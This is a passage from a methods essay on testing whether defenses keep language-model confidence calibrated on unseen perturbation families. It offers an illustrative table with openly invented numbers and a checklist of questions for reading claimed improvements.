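A suitable test would fit the curve on clean questions, apply it unchanged to typos, paraphrases and other families of perturbation, and report the average and worst results. It could also fit the curve with one style of distractor and test it on another. The controls should include a temperature fitted on the same validation labels, and repeated sampling with the same number of model calls.

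Neither CaliDist's average reduction nor the gains from noise training settle whether a defense for language models keeps confidence calibrated on unseen perturbation families.

### What a report should contain

The main results fit in one table. Suppose a team trains a defense on character noise, formatting and irrelevant context, tunes it on speech errors, and holds out word substitution and paraphrase. Paraphrase is the worst family in every row (invented numbers):

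| Method | Accuracy | Signed gap | AUROC | Clean ECE | Average ECE | Light | Heavy | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.70 | +0.16 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Undefended, clean temperature | 0.70 | +0.09 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Undefended, seen temperature | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 0.72 | +0.14 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
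| Clean fine-tuning, seen temperature | 0.72 | +0.04 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Defense | 0.73 | +0.05 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Defense, seen temperature | 0.73 | +0.03 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| *Reference: undefended, held-out temperature* | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | n/a | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All columns except clean ECE are for the held-out families. Every number needs an interval, and the scores for individual cells can go in an appendix.

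This defense cuts held-out ECE from 0.17 to 0.07, but clean fine-tuning with the seen temperature also reaches 0.07 and does slightly better on the worst family. When the defense gets the same temperature correction, its ECE is only 0.01 lower than that of clean fine-tuning, both on average and on the worst family, and most test sets are too small to detect that difference. The defense also has a lower ECE on clean questions, which may be a better reason to use it.

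Below the table, the report should list the seen and held-out families, the number of settings tried for each method, the seeds, the questions per cell and the share of perturbed questions that reviewers checked. Readers can then put these questions to a claimed improvement:

1. Does any test family change the input in the same way as a family used for training or tuning?
2. How much of the gain remains when the control is clean fine-tuning with the seen temperature?
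3. Did ECE fall because the model became more accurate, because it became less confident, or both?
4. Did AUROC improve, or would users still be unable to tell which answers to check?
5. Is the worst family better too, and is it one that users are likely to produce?
6. What happened on clean questions, where a correction for heavy noise can cause underconfidence?
7. Did the team choose the families, severities and main score before it saw any results?
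8. Does the defense need labels, extra model calls or batches of similar inputs that its users won't have?
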